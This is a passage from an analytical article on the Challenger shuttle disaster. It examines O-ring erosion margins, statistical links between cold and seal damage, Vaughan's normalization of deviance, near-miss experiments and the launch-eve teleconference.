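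Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Rogers Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half, dividing 0.125 by 0.053. The Commission's questioner replied, and Mulloy agreed, that the earlier readiness reviews had relied on a margin of only about 5 percent, comparing the calculated maximum of 0.090 with the 0.095 at which a ring had sealed.

Then 51-B came back with erosion almost twice the calculated maximum and deeper than any ring had survived in the tests. Mulloy explained that the limit of 0.090 applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. He blamed the leak check, which was done at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure the putty could hold even if the ring was bad. Checks at 200, which the field joints already had, would always blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. This was a sensible explanation of the nozzle failure. But a leak check can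 only show that a ring holds pressure on the ground, not that it will seal quickly enough at ignition. In October 1985, gas blew past the primary rings of two field joints that had passed the check at 200.

Feynman also examined how officials calculated erosion. The modelers assumed that a jet of hot gas struck the ring, and they worked out the heat at that point from reasonable physics. They then estimated the lost rubber with a formula suggested by data on a similar material. Those data lay roughly along a line on logarithmic scales, so the modelers assumed that erosion varied as the 0.58 power of the heat, the exponent that fitted best. Under this formula, doubling the heat removes about one and a half times as much rubber.

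Some of the data points were twice the value of the fitted curve, and others were half. Feynman argued that erosion could therefore be twice the predicted amount even if the rest of the model was right. The rest was also wrong, because the strength of the jet depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict. Doubling Thiokol's maximum of 0.090 inch gives 0.180, well past the depth at which rings failed in tests, so a 5 percent margin was far too small.

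Engineers use fitted formulas all the time, and Feynman did not object to this one as such. He wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" His objection applies to any calculation made without an estimate of its error. It would be much weaker against a formula with realistic error bars and a safety margin several times wider than them.

Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette only partly fits the shuttle. A player who knows that one chamber in six is loaded, and spins the cylinder each time, learns nothing about the odds from surviving. NASA did not know its odds, so its successful flights were some evidence about them. Twenty-four successes are good evidence against a risk as high as 1 in 6, which would have produced a clean record only 1.3 percent of the time, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 50. The comparison works best against the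 argument Feynman was answering, that a particular kind of damage was safe because the last flight had survived it. He noted that erosion and blow-by varied from flight to flight and joint to joint for reasons that nobody understood, so the next flight could be worse.

Feynman found similar reasoning about the main engines. NASA seemed to have started with the Federal Aviation Administration's rule for civil aircraft engines, which required two samples to run without failure for twice the certified time. Inspectors then found cracks in turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel pump after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds. Anyone who objected that this dropped the factor of two was told that the limit was conservative, because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks and half of that is 1,900. But two other turbines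 that had run at least as long as that one had 17 cracked blades between them. Nobody knew when the cracks found at 1,375 seconds had started, either, because the previous inspection had been at 1,100. Finally, although the aviation rule counted cracks as failures, NASA argued that a blade had failed only if it broke, and by that definition no engine had failed.

### Cold joints and damaged seals

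The flight record also had information about temperature. On the 23 flights with recovered boosters, joint temperatures at launch ranged from 53°F (12°C) to 81°F (27°C). Four of these flights had joints colder than 65°F (18°C), at 53, 57, 58 and 63°F, and all four came back with damage in a field joint. Three of the 19 warmer flights had such damage.

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be scattered at random among the 23. The chance that all four cold flights would be damaged is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 0.4 percent.

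That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Rogers Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. No flight fell between 63 and 66°F, so 65°F was a natural choice, but it also made the link between cold and damage look strongest. If the line is moved to just above 67°F, using the flight temperatures in Simonoff (1999), four of eight colder flights and three of 15 warmer ones had damage. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 16 percent of the time.

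The figure of 0.4 percent also depends on what counts as damage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident counted erosion, blow-by or excessive heating. The flight at 63°F had only signs of heat on a field-joint ring, and leaving it out raises the figure to 4 percent. The flight at 75°F had blow-by but no erosion in its field joints, and leaving out that flight instead lowers the figure to about 0.2 percent.

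Leak-check pressure could also have caused what looks like an effect of cold, because all four cold flights came after the pressure for field joints was raised to 200 psi. The link between cold and damage weakens but remains when we compare only the 15 flights with the higher pressure. All four cold flights had damage, as did two of the 11 warmer ones, and a split this uneven would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time.

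A stricter test would use only flights made after someone had proposed that cold made blow-by more likely. Thiokol first told Marshall this on 8 February 1985, two weeks after the flight at 53°F. Nine more flights followed before Challenger's last. One of them was cold, and it had field-joint damage, as did one of the eight warm flights. That is consistent with the idea, but if temperature had no effect, there was still a 22 percent chance that the cold flight would be one of the two with damage.

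The Commission overstated the opposite case when it concluded that damage was almost a certainty below 65°F. All four flights below that temperature had damage, but that is compatible with a true damage rate as low as 47 percent, by the same arithmetic that makes 24 safe flights compatible with a high risk of loss. The Commission also reported damage on three of the 20 warmer flights, which counts the fourth shuttle flight as undamaged although nobody inspected its boosters.

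On the night before the launch, the discussion drew on a graph that showed only the seven flights with damaged rings. The coldest flight had the most damaged rings, the flight at 75°F had the second most, and the flights in between had fewer, so the points made a rough U and seemed to show no effect of temperature. The graph left out the 16 undamaged flights because people thought they were irrelevant to the question of temperature. But all 16 had launched at 66°F or above, and without them nobody could see that damage was rare in warm weather but occurred on every flight below 66°F.

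In *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, Cherry asks how people would have read the graph if the flight at 75°F had had one damaged ring instead of two. The U shape would have disappeared and the points would have sloped toward more damage at lower temperatures, so the reading of the whole graph may have depended on one ring.

### From 53°F to 31°F

Launch officials needed to know the chance of losing the vehicle at the forecast temperature of 31°F (−1°C), not whether seals suffered more damage below 65°F. The forecast was 22°F colder than any earlier launch, and the earlier launches spanned a range of only 28°F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) called the step from those launches to 31°F an enormous extrapolation.

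In 1989, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk of joint erosion using only data from before the accident, in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. Draper (1995) described their method in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*. Each of the 23 flights in the data had six field joints, so they had 138 joints, each with or without erosion of the primary ring. They treated the joints as independent and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with some quantity. Their model assumed that each degree of cooling multiplied the odds of erosion by a fixed amount. To measure the uncertainty in their estimate, they used the fitted curve to simulate many alternative flight records and fitted a new curve to each.

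The National Research Council had published much the same calculation the year before to illustrate the method. In its version, the odds of erosion at the higher leak-check pressure are e^(8.3 − 0.17t), where t is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The chance of erosion is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Each 10-degree drop in temperature multiplies the odds by about 5.5.

This gives each joint about a 3 percent chance of erosion at 70°F, 33 percent at 53°F, and 95 percent at 31°F. The 53°F figure works out to two joints out of six, the number that eroded on the flight at that temperature. Temperature had a statistically significant effect on field-joint erosion, but leak-check pressure did not. The committee found the pressure result curious, since the Commission had blamed the pressure for causing holes in the putty.

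Erosion alone does not destroy a shuttle, so the committee multiplied the chance of erosion by the chances of the later steps. Gas had passed 29 percent of eroded rings, and had damaged the secondary ring in 29 percent of those cases. The committee had no data on the last step, failure of the secondary ring, and left its probability as an unknown. If we assume that the secondary ring would have failed one time in four, the chance of losing the shuttle at 31°F is about 11 percent for the six joints together. At 70°F, the same equations give about 1 in 300. Dalal and colleagues estimated a chance of at least 13 percent at 31°F, and at least 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F (16°C).

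Michael Lavine objected in 1991 that the flight data could not support such a confident forecast. Several curves fit equally well between 53 and 81°F but diverge below that range, and no flight had launched at those lower temperatures to show which was right. Draper reported that Lavine dropped the logistic curve and assumed little more than that the joints were independent and that colder joints eroded at least as often as warmer ones. The estimated chance that a joint would erode at 31°F could then be anything from 33 to 100 percent. The lower figure comes from the coldest flight, at 53°F, on which two of the six joints eroded. On these assumptions 31°F can't be any safer than 53°F, but the data don't show how much worse it is.

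Lavine was right about the curve. Dalal and colleagues had put the chance of erosion at 31°F between 50 and 100 percent, with a median of 95. Draper calculated that a range this narrow was equivalent to observing about three joints at 31°F, though none had been observed at that temperature. He averaged six models, weighting each by how well it fitted the data. The five that included temperature gave nearly the same results over the observed range but differed widely at 31°F. The sixth, in which temperature had no effect, got a weight of half a percent. The average chance of erosion stayed at 88 percent, but the range widened to between 33 and 100 percent, equivalent to observing about one joint.

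None of this made the launch look safer. Lavine's lowest value, put through the committee's later steps with the same guess about the secondary ring, still gives a risk of about 4 percent, roughly 4,000 times management's figure. People could see that without knowing the exact shape of the curve, as long as they accepted that cold could not make the seals better. Bench tests gave them good reason to accept this, having already shown that cold rubber was slower to spring back. The estimates for the later steps are much less certain. The committee found no sign that temperature affected those steps, but it had only seven cases of blow-by past an eroded ring and two of damage to a secondary ring, so few that it could hardly have detected an effect.

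### Whether the engineers could have drawn the graph

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on chart design, partly blamed Thiokol's engineers. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that they had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. None of the 13 charts they sent NASA plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte drew the graph he thought they should have shown, with a damage index on the vertical axis and temperature on the horizontal axis. The forecast temperature for the launch was far to the left of every earlier flight. Simonoff similarly wrote that a graph of all the flights would certainly have raised some alarms, but that nobody ever made one.

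Wade Robison, Roger Boisjoly and colleagues replied to Tufte in 2002, in *Representation and Misrepresentation*. Boisjoly was one of the engineers Tufte had criticized, so he was defending himself, but he also knew what information the engineers had. He and his co-authors argued that Tufte had used temperatures the engineers did not have, mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, and plotted the wrong kind of damage. The engineers were worried about blow-by, which Tufte's index combined with erosion.

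The air temperature at launch could differ from the temperature of the seals. According to Boisjoly's account in the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*, the days before the January 1985 flight had been as cold as 18 to 22°F (−8 to −6°C), but the air had warmed to between 60 and 65°F by launch time. The seals were still at 53°F. Plotting damage against air temperature at launch would therefore have moved this flight, the worst case of field-joint damage, several degrees closer to the ordinary flights. Engineers calculated the 53°F figure only after they had found the damage, as nobody had measured it at the time.

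The argument about blow-by is also correct, but it makes the engineers' case harder to show on a graph. Before Challenger's last launch, gas had blown past field-joint rings on only two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. A graph of blow-by alone would have had one point near each end of the temperature range and nothing in between. Boisjoly relied instead on the appearance of the soot, which after the cold flight was jet black and covered more than 100 degrees of the joint's circumference. This was good evidence for an engineer who had seen the joint and knew how rubber behaves in the cold, but a plot of counts could not show it.

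Tufte was right that a graph of all damage against joint temperature would have shown a pattern, but as Robison and Boisjoly pointed out, the engineers could not simply have looked up the numbers for it. NASA or Thiokol could have calculated the joint temperatures of the undamaged flights at any time in the year after January 1985, but doing it in the few hours between the forecast and the teleconference would have been much harder.

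## Normalization of deviance and the acceptance of seal damage

By the evening of 27 January 1986, when engineers and managers argued about cold seals, NASA had been flying with damaged seals for more than four years. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings, but by 1985 reviewers treated a burned ring as a familiar finding that they could already explain. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of change the normalization of deviance. People notice a departure from what they expected, study it and find reasons to accept it. Each time they accept a little more, until they consider the departure normal.

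### How acceptance builds on itself

Vaughan was comparing cases of misconduct by organizations and wanted one that did not involve a profit-making company. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalled that the Presidential Commission's report seemed to describe such a case, in which managers broke safety rules to keep to a launch schedule. She compared the three most controversial apparent violations with NASA's written procedures and, in the 13th month of the project, realized that they complied with the rules. She then reconstructed the history of decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of archived NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

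Vaughan found five steps that repeated from launch to launch. Technicians found damage that signaled danger, officials formally recognized the increased risk, engineers analyzed the damage, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. A safe return made that acceptance a precedent. The first acceptance also set a numerical standard, so engineers could compare new damage with earlier damage instead of with the undamaged ring that the design assumed. She called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

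Vaughan explained why repeated seal damage did not cause alarm. Damage on one flight followed by several clean flights was a mixed signal. Damage with an unusual cause was a weak signal, because the cause seemed unlikely to recur. By the time most flights came back with damage, people were used to it.

Normalization of deviance differs from rule-breaking. Members of the Commission were angry that Mulloy had waived a launch constraint, which they took to mean that he had ignored it. Vaughan found that NASA officials signed a waiver only after an extra review. Feynman was astonished to read "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle and traced them to a 1981 NASA document, written before the first launch. The document required engineers to decide, after taking every precaution, whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

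The people involved were not reckless in the sense of taking a risk they believed to be unjustified. According to Vaughan, the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had produced the charts and risk assessments that supported the earlier flights, and they had once caused a two-month launch delay. Nor were the engineers simply complacent. At the lowest level of review, they argued for whole days over thick packages of charts, and their close study of the damage gave everyone else a reason to stop worrying.

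Later writers often use the term more loosely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes departures from safety protocols becoming ingrained in an organization. Safety+Health's *On Research* (2023), an interview about a research review, describes norms shifting away from the original operating procedures. Both descriptions fit a factory crew that has skipped a checklist step for years. At NASA, people mostly followed the procedures, but the procedures allowed more damage over time.

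Vaughan went too far, though, when she wrote that nobody had violated any rules. Marshall's booster office broke one when it failed to report the July 1985 launch constraint to Houston. That lapse was small compared with the main decisions, which went through official channels, but it kept the problem from people who might have judged it differently.

### Joint rotation, 1977 to 1980

The first departure from expectations came in the 1977 ground pressure test, when the joint opened instead of closing. Leon Ray objected that October. In January 1978 he wrote a memo, signed by his branch chief John Miller, that called it mandatory to seal the joint properly with shims, thin metal strips that tighten the fit, to prevent hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply. A second memo a year later warned that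 the opening joint made the primary ring work in a way that violated industry and government practice, and that the secondary ring could come away from the metal completely.

Ray then took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. People at one of them, Precision Rubber Products, told him the gap was larger than any they had experience with. Their first thought was that NASA was asking the ring to do more than it was designed to do and should consider another type of seal.

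Up to this point, the engineers at Marshall had judged the joint by accepted practice for O-rings, and it failed that standard. In 1980 a committee that NASA had set up to check whether the shuttle was fit to fly asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F (4 to 32°C). NASA answered that its specialists had reviewed the joint with larger O-rings and thicker shims and found the safety factors adequate, and that the laboratory tests, seven motor firings and two burst tests were sufficient. NASA was now judging the joint by the tests it had passed rather than by what O-ring makers considered sound.

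Vaughan used Ray's 1977 report as an example of how the Commission misread the record. She pointed out that Ray had called making no change unacceptable, not the design itself, and that he had listed changes that would help and later joined the team that made them. The Commission quoted Ray correctly in its chapter on the joint, but in its appendix of documents it introduced his page as the earliest known sign "that the joint design was unacceptable". Vaughan was right that Marshall had acted on some of Ray's advice. But Ray had ranked a redesigned tang as the best long-term fix, and NASA's 1980 answer mentioned only rings and shims. In 1984 Ray was still disputing Thiokol's figures for how far the joint opened.

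### From two seals to one, 1981 to 1983

The 0.053 inch of erosion on the second flight, in November 1981, was in the aft field joint of the right booster, the same joint that failed on Challenger. At that time the design allowed for no erosion. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty and began testing other ways of applying it. No one mentioned the erosion at the headquarters review for the next flight, in March 1982, and Marshall did not enter it in the system that tracked other flight anomalies.

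NASA recovered the boosters from six of the next seven flights and found no damage in their field joints. Vaughan described this kind of mixed signal. NASA switched to a new putty in the summer of 1983 because the manufacturer had stopped making the old one, but four of the six flights came before the switch. The new putty could not explain why those four had no damage, so they were not evidence that anyone had found the cause.

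Tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that, as Ray had argued for years, they could not count on the secondary ring once the joint had opened. In December they changed the joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, which made the waiver of March 1983 necessary. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle program manager, approved the change after a telephone call with Mulloy and written agreement from some offices at Johnson, without convening the board that controlled program requirements.

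NASA had formally moved from relying on two seals to relying on one, but the people who approved the change still counted on both. Lunney told the Commission that he had expected the backup to work most of the time and to be unavailable only when the dimensions of the parts all erred in the worst direction. Mulloy, Judson Lovingood and George Hardy, who had managed the booster project before Mulloy, thought the same. Howard McIntosh, who wrote the argument for flying with a single working seal, believed the joint was still 1R (redundant). He cited a test in which it had moved by only 0.030 inch (0.8 mm), which he thought was too little to unseat the secondary ring. L. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver at headquarters, remembered the boosters as one of the least worrying parts of the program.

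The officials who relied on the waiver privately counted on the second ring. Their belief had some support, since Thiokol and Marshall disagreed about the measurements, but neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver mentioned this belief. The waiver argued that one ring was enough, and counting on a second made the officials feel safer than that argument justified.

### A permitted depth of erosion, 1984

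In February 1984, flight 41-B returned with erosion in a field joint, the first in more than two years. The events that followed closely match Vaughan's cycle.

| Step | After flight 41-B |
|---|---|
| Signal of danger | Technicians find erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint |
| Official recognition | Thiokol files a problem report, and Marshall starts tracking the erosion |
| Review | On 8 March, Thiokol tells Mulloy that erosion can reach 0.090 inch at most and that a ring has sealed with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion |
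| Official acceptance | On 30 March, the headquarters review accepts "the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| Launch | Flight 41-C lifts off on 6 April |

Erosion, until then an unwelcome event with a suspected cause, was now permitted up to a set depth. Marshall's problem report listed the remedial action as "none required" and the erosion as no constraint to future launches. Flight 41-C came back with signs of heat on a field-joint ring, and on the next flight a field-joint ring eroded again. Both findings were within the new limit.

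Several people objected. Keith Coates of Marshall complained on 29 February that Thiokol had not shown how well a ring would seal with 0.065 inch (1.7 mm) of erosion and that its plans to solve the problem were very weak. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, United Space Boosters, knew the Titan's history and thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's. He warned Mulloy that gas burning through the primary ring would strike the secondary ring through the same single hole, and he asked for a panel to study whether the joint needed putty at all. Miller warned that if putty was lost, both rings could burn.

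NASA headquarters took the erosion seriously enough to order a formal review of the joints on 5 April. Thiokol sent a plan in May but gave its final answer only in August 1985. NASA flew nine shuttle missions between the order and that answer.

The permitted erosion depth also made other risks easier to accept. In April 1984, Brian Russell of Thiokol concluded that the leak check at 200 pounds per square inch might be causing more erosion. Thiokol and NASA kept the higher pressure, and from 1985 used it on the nozzle joints too, because it was a better test of whether the ring was sound. Risking more erosion to test for a different fault was reasonable only if erosion could never go deeper than a ring could withstand.

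### Damage beyond the limit, 1985

Gas blew past the primary rings of two field joints on flight 51-C in January 1985, and the heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. A week after the launch, Mulloy sent an urgent message demanding a summary of every case of erosion and blow-by, the reasons for accepting them, and an explanation of what would limit the flow of gas past a primary ring. If Thiokol did not have all the answers that day, he wanted to see the logic on a chart with blanks to fill in.

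On 8 February, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis so far. Thiokol reported that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, and it concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". It also called the cold spell the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Such weather seemed unlikely to return soon, so the damage was a weak signal in Vaughan's sense. By the headquarters review on 21 February, all that remained of the analysis was a single reference, which called the erosion and blow-by acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy" and did not mention temperature.

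On 25 June, eight weeks after flight 51-B launched, technicians in Utah opened one of its nozzle joints. Another shuttle had flown in the meantime. The primary ring had burned far past the calculated maximum, and the secondary ring behind it had sealed but had lost 0.032 inch (0.8 mm). Mulloy told the Commission that burning on a secondary ring was a new event that "we certainly did not understand". He imposed the launch constraint in July, then waived it for the next shuttle, which took off on 29 July, and for five more flights before Challenger's last flight.

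For each waiver, Mulloy said, he had to show that the latest damage was within the "experience base", meaning the range already seen in flights and tests. Under that rule, whenever a flight returns safely with damage beyond that range, the range grows for the next flight. At a hearing, a questioner said that when erosion exceeded the expected maximum, Mulloy had decided that the joint could tolerate it and still had a margin. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the 51-B ring.

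Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joints as well. The limit on field-joint erosion came from the same kind of analysis that had just failed for the nozzle. Mulloy blamed the nozzle damage on a weak leak check and said the field joints already had the stronger one.

Roger Boisjoly drew a different conclusion on 31 July. He wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the old position of flying without fear of failure had been a mistake, and that if the same thing happened in a field joint, success or failure would be "a jump ball". Vaughan argued that the memo was a weaker warning than it looks, because "catastrophe" was a formal category at NASA that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which goes beyond applying a formal category. Vaughan's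 better argument was that Boisjoly asked for a team to solve the problem and did not ask NASA to stop flying.

Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on 19 August. In their paper, they called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and urged faster work on a fix, but also concluded that flying was safe as long as the joints passed the 200-pound leak check and met requirements for cleanliness and squeeze. Thiokol set up a task force the next day and soon had 43 possible designs for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report on the task force's lack of support with the word "HELP!" He had come to think Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals, but he told the Commission that he had said so "not to the right people".

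According to Russell, Marshall's director of engineering wanted problems closed if they had been open for more than six months. In December, Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problems, including the one with the launch constraint, although it was still testing possible fixes. When the Commission asked Russell why he had recommended closure, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, someone recorded the problem as "considered closed" in Marshall's tracking system. Mulloy said that he had rejected the request and that the entry was a mistake. Because of the entry, the quality staff at the reviews for Challenger had no open constraint to ask about.

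### Experiments on near misses

Vaughan's account depends on people finding a safe return reassuring even when luck played a part. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested this in experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

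On one reading of these ratings, the mistake was to judge the managers by outcome at all, not to treat the near miss like a success. If only luck separated the outcomes, all three managers deserved the same rating. People who judge by outcome overlook a bad decision until it leads to failure, and only then condemn it.

In the second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley studied what people did next. In one, all participants read the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. The published screens show a computer task in which participants entered each day's operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage, with payoffs for the students. People who knew about a near miss chose the riskier option more readily because the situation felt safer to them.

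Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a rational response to new evidence did not explain the results. Surviving a dangerous event is some evidence that a system can survive such events, so a rational person might lower the estimated chance of failure. But participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimates, and they had learned nothing they could have used to calculate new ones.

A safe flight can even raise the estimated risk of a loss. Suppose a manager believes that hot gas will reach the backup seal on one flight in 1,000, and that the backup will then fail half the time. The estimated risk of a loss is 1 in 2,000 per flight. On the 15th flight, gas reaches the backup and it holds. The manager can reasonably lower the backup's estimated failure rate to, say, one in three. But the record now suggests that gas reaches the backup about once in 15 flights. The new estimated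 risk is 1 in 45 per flight, about 44 times as high as before.

How people interpret a near miss also affects the risks they take. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate danger and take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The paper's title refers to near misses that "amplify or attenuate" risky decisions because the effect is different when people see a near miss as a disaster that nearly occurred.

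In BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, the researcher Madsen reported that NASA cataloged near misses better and used them more when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Columbia flew when reporting was low, and Vaughan saw the same gradual acceptance of damage in its history of foam strikes as in the erosion of the O-rings. Figures for reported near misses are hard to interpret, however, because a low count can mean either that little went wrong or that few people reported what did.

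The experiments support one step in Vaughan's explanation. They show how individuals react to a near miss in an exercise with small stakes and no colleagues to argue with. The booster engineers worked on the same joint for years, with tests, reviews and people like Ray who disagreed. An experiment lasting about an hour can't show whether that setting weakens the effect or, as Vaughan believed, helps to produce it.

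Most of the evidence for the process as a whole comes from case studies. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) collected research from high-risk industries and drew up a framework of the factors involved, including production pressure, culture and a lack of negative consequences. They called the framework preliminary and hoped it would guide studies using primary data. They also noted that researchers had found normalization in several well-known disasters. This evidence calls for caution because a collection of disasters can't show how often the same process ends harmlessly.

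### Telling normalization from learning

Vaughan accused the Commission of hindsight. Its investigators knew which part had failed, so they pulled the risk charts only for the boosters. They searched the archive by keyword and name, which separated memos from the events around them. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before the launch, but the Commission took testimony from only the seven who had opposed launching.

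The same objection applies to Vaughan's own concept, the normalization of deviance. She picked the seal decisions because the Commission had reported broken rules, and the Commission had examined those decisions only because a shuttle was lost. Officials had also accepted risks in many other parts of the shuttle, and very few of those parts ever caused the loss of a shuttle. If most of them went through the same five steps, going through the steps does not make a decision bad. Vaughan acknowledged something close to this when she wrote that the gradual acceptance of anomalies is part of all change.

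*Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu, 2024) defines the process as the gradual acceptance of deviations from "correct or proper" decisions, behaviors or conditions. To apply this definition before an accident, someone would already have to know which decisions were correct, and Thiokol and Marshall were arguing about that.

Engineers must be free to learn that a part tolerates more than they expected, or no new machine would fly. Russell described to the Commission how Thiokol normally handled a problem. When it found a loose bolt after one flight, it changed the engineering and the procedures, verified that the change worked, and was then ready to close the problem. To judge the seal decisions fairly, we must consider only what people had on paper before 28 January 1986 and whether it supported their reasons for flying.

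The decisions up to 1982 were defensible by that standard. Marshall had changed the rings and shims, the motor firings had gone well, and erosion had appeared in only one field joint. The engineers also learned later, from hot-gas tests, that a ring could seal despite deeper erosion.

The case is weaker from 1984, because officials approved flights before they had the evidence, which came late or not at all. In December 1983 Marshall told Thiokol to provide data on how the leak check affected the putty. In March 1985 people at Marshall were complaining that Thiokol had done nothing about it. If officials had based their confidence on the tests, the delay should have held up a launch, but it never did.

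Mulloy's explanation of the 51-B damage, that a faulty ring had got through a weak leak check, can also be tested. If it was right, nozzle rings that passed the stronger check should have sealed. The Commission's table of damage shows blow-by in both nozzle joints of flight 51-G in June 1985, and in one nozzle joint on each of the last two flights before Challenger's. All four joints had passed the stronger check. No secondary ring burned again, so the check may well have helped. But gas was still getting past rings that Mulloy considered proven, and he used the same check to argue that the field joints were safe.

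The clearest evidence is that a headquarters review in February 1985 contradicted NASA's Critical Items List. Since December 1982, the list had classed the field joint as having no dependable backup, and headquarters had signed a waiver for that reason. Yet in the review, headquarters accepted blow-by partly because of "redundancy," meaning that the joint had a backup. Anyone who compared the two documents that February could have seen the contradiction without knowing that Challenger would be lost.

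## Who had to prove what on the night before launch

In the reviews of 1984 and 1985, Thiokol and Marshall had to explain why the shuttle could fly with damaged seals, though their explanations had gaps. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers argued that Challenger should wait for warmer weather. Several of them later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution has it, so an unsure jury must acquit. In a readiness review, the people who want to fly normally have it, so unsure reviewers should delay. If the burden shifts to the people who want to wait, the same doubt leads to a launch, even though nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

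Suppose everyone at a review agrees that the next launch has a 10 percent chance of destroying the shuttle. The shuttle stays on the ground if a launch requires someone to show that the risk is below 1 percent, but it flies if a delay requires someone to show that a loss is more likely than not. These two rules lead to opposite decisions for any risk between 1 and 50 percent. Statisticians' later estimates for a launch at 31°F all fall in that range, from about 4 percent to 13 percent or more.

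The second rule is hard to defend once we compare how bad a loss would be with how bad a delay would be. If waiting would remove the risk, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a loss, multiplied by the harm from a loss, exceeds the harm from waiting. A threshold of 50 percent therefore makes sense only if losing a shuttle and its crew is twice as bad as a delay. If it is 1,000 times as bad, any risk above 1 in 1,000 justifies waiting.

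### Thiokol's recommendation

NASA called off a launch attempt on 27 January because of crosswinds and planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's chronology, Larry Wear, a Marshall manager, was the first to ask Thiokol whether the cold forecast was a concern. Thiokol's engineers in Utah spent the afternoon and evening preparing charts, many of them handwritten. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, had told them to recommend a specific launch temperature and wanted engineers, not program managers, to make the decision.

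The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m., with more than 30 people listening in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that the primary ring would take longer to move into place in the cold, which hardens the rubber and thickens the grease around it. If gas was still leaking past it when the joint opened, the secondary ring might no longer be able to seal. He said pushing a cold ring into the gap would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

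Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the conclusion that Challenger should not fly with its O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Thiokol expected the O-rings to be about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. Mulloy then asked Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

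The 53°F limit was easy to attack because it was the lowest temperature in the flight record, not a calculation of what the seals could withstand. At the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's hearing on 25 February, Neil Armstrong asked what was conservative about it, since the flight at that temperature had come back with bad blow-by. Lund answered that Thiokol had wanted to stay within its experience, and Russell said the data had not pointed to any other number. But the lack of a calculated limit gave no reason to think 29°F was safe.

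### Marshall's objections

George Hardy, by then Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said during the call that he was appalled, and also that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. He later explained that he had meant he was appalled by the company's interpretation of some of the data.

Mulloy objected in more detail. NASA had accepted flying with a single effective seal in each joint since 1982, and he saw nothing in Thiokol's data that changed the reasons for accepting it. NASA's launch rules set no minimum temperature for the joints, and he did not want to add one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He was thinking about a permanent rule, and he agreed that he might have said a 53°F limit could hold up launches until April. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, was thinking about one flight, and McDonald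 recalled him expecting mornings to be back in the fifties by Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

NASA officials later said they had not accepted the first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The objection had some merit, because gas had also blown past seals on a flight at 75°F, and Lund pointed out that ten motors, with 30 joints in all, had flown at temperatures in between without any blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the soot was different. After the warm flight, a colleague had seen gray splotches over about 40 degrees of the joint's circumference, whereas the cold flight had left a wide, jet-black arc.

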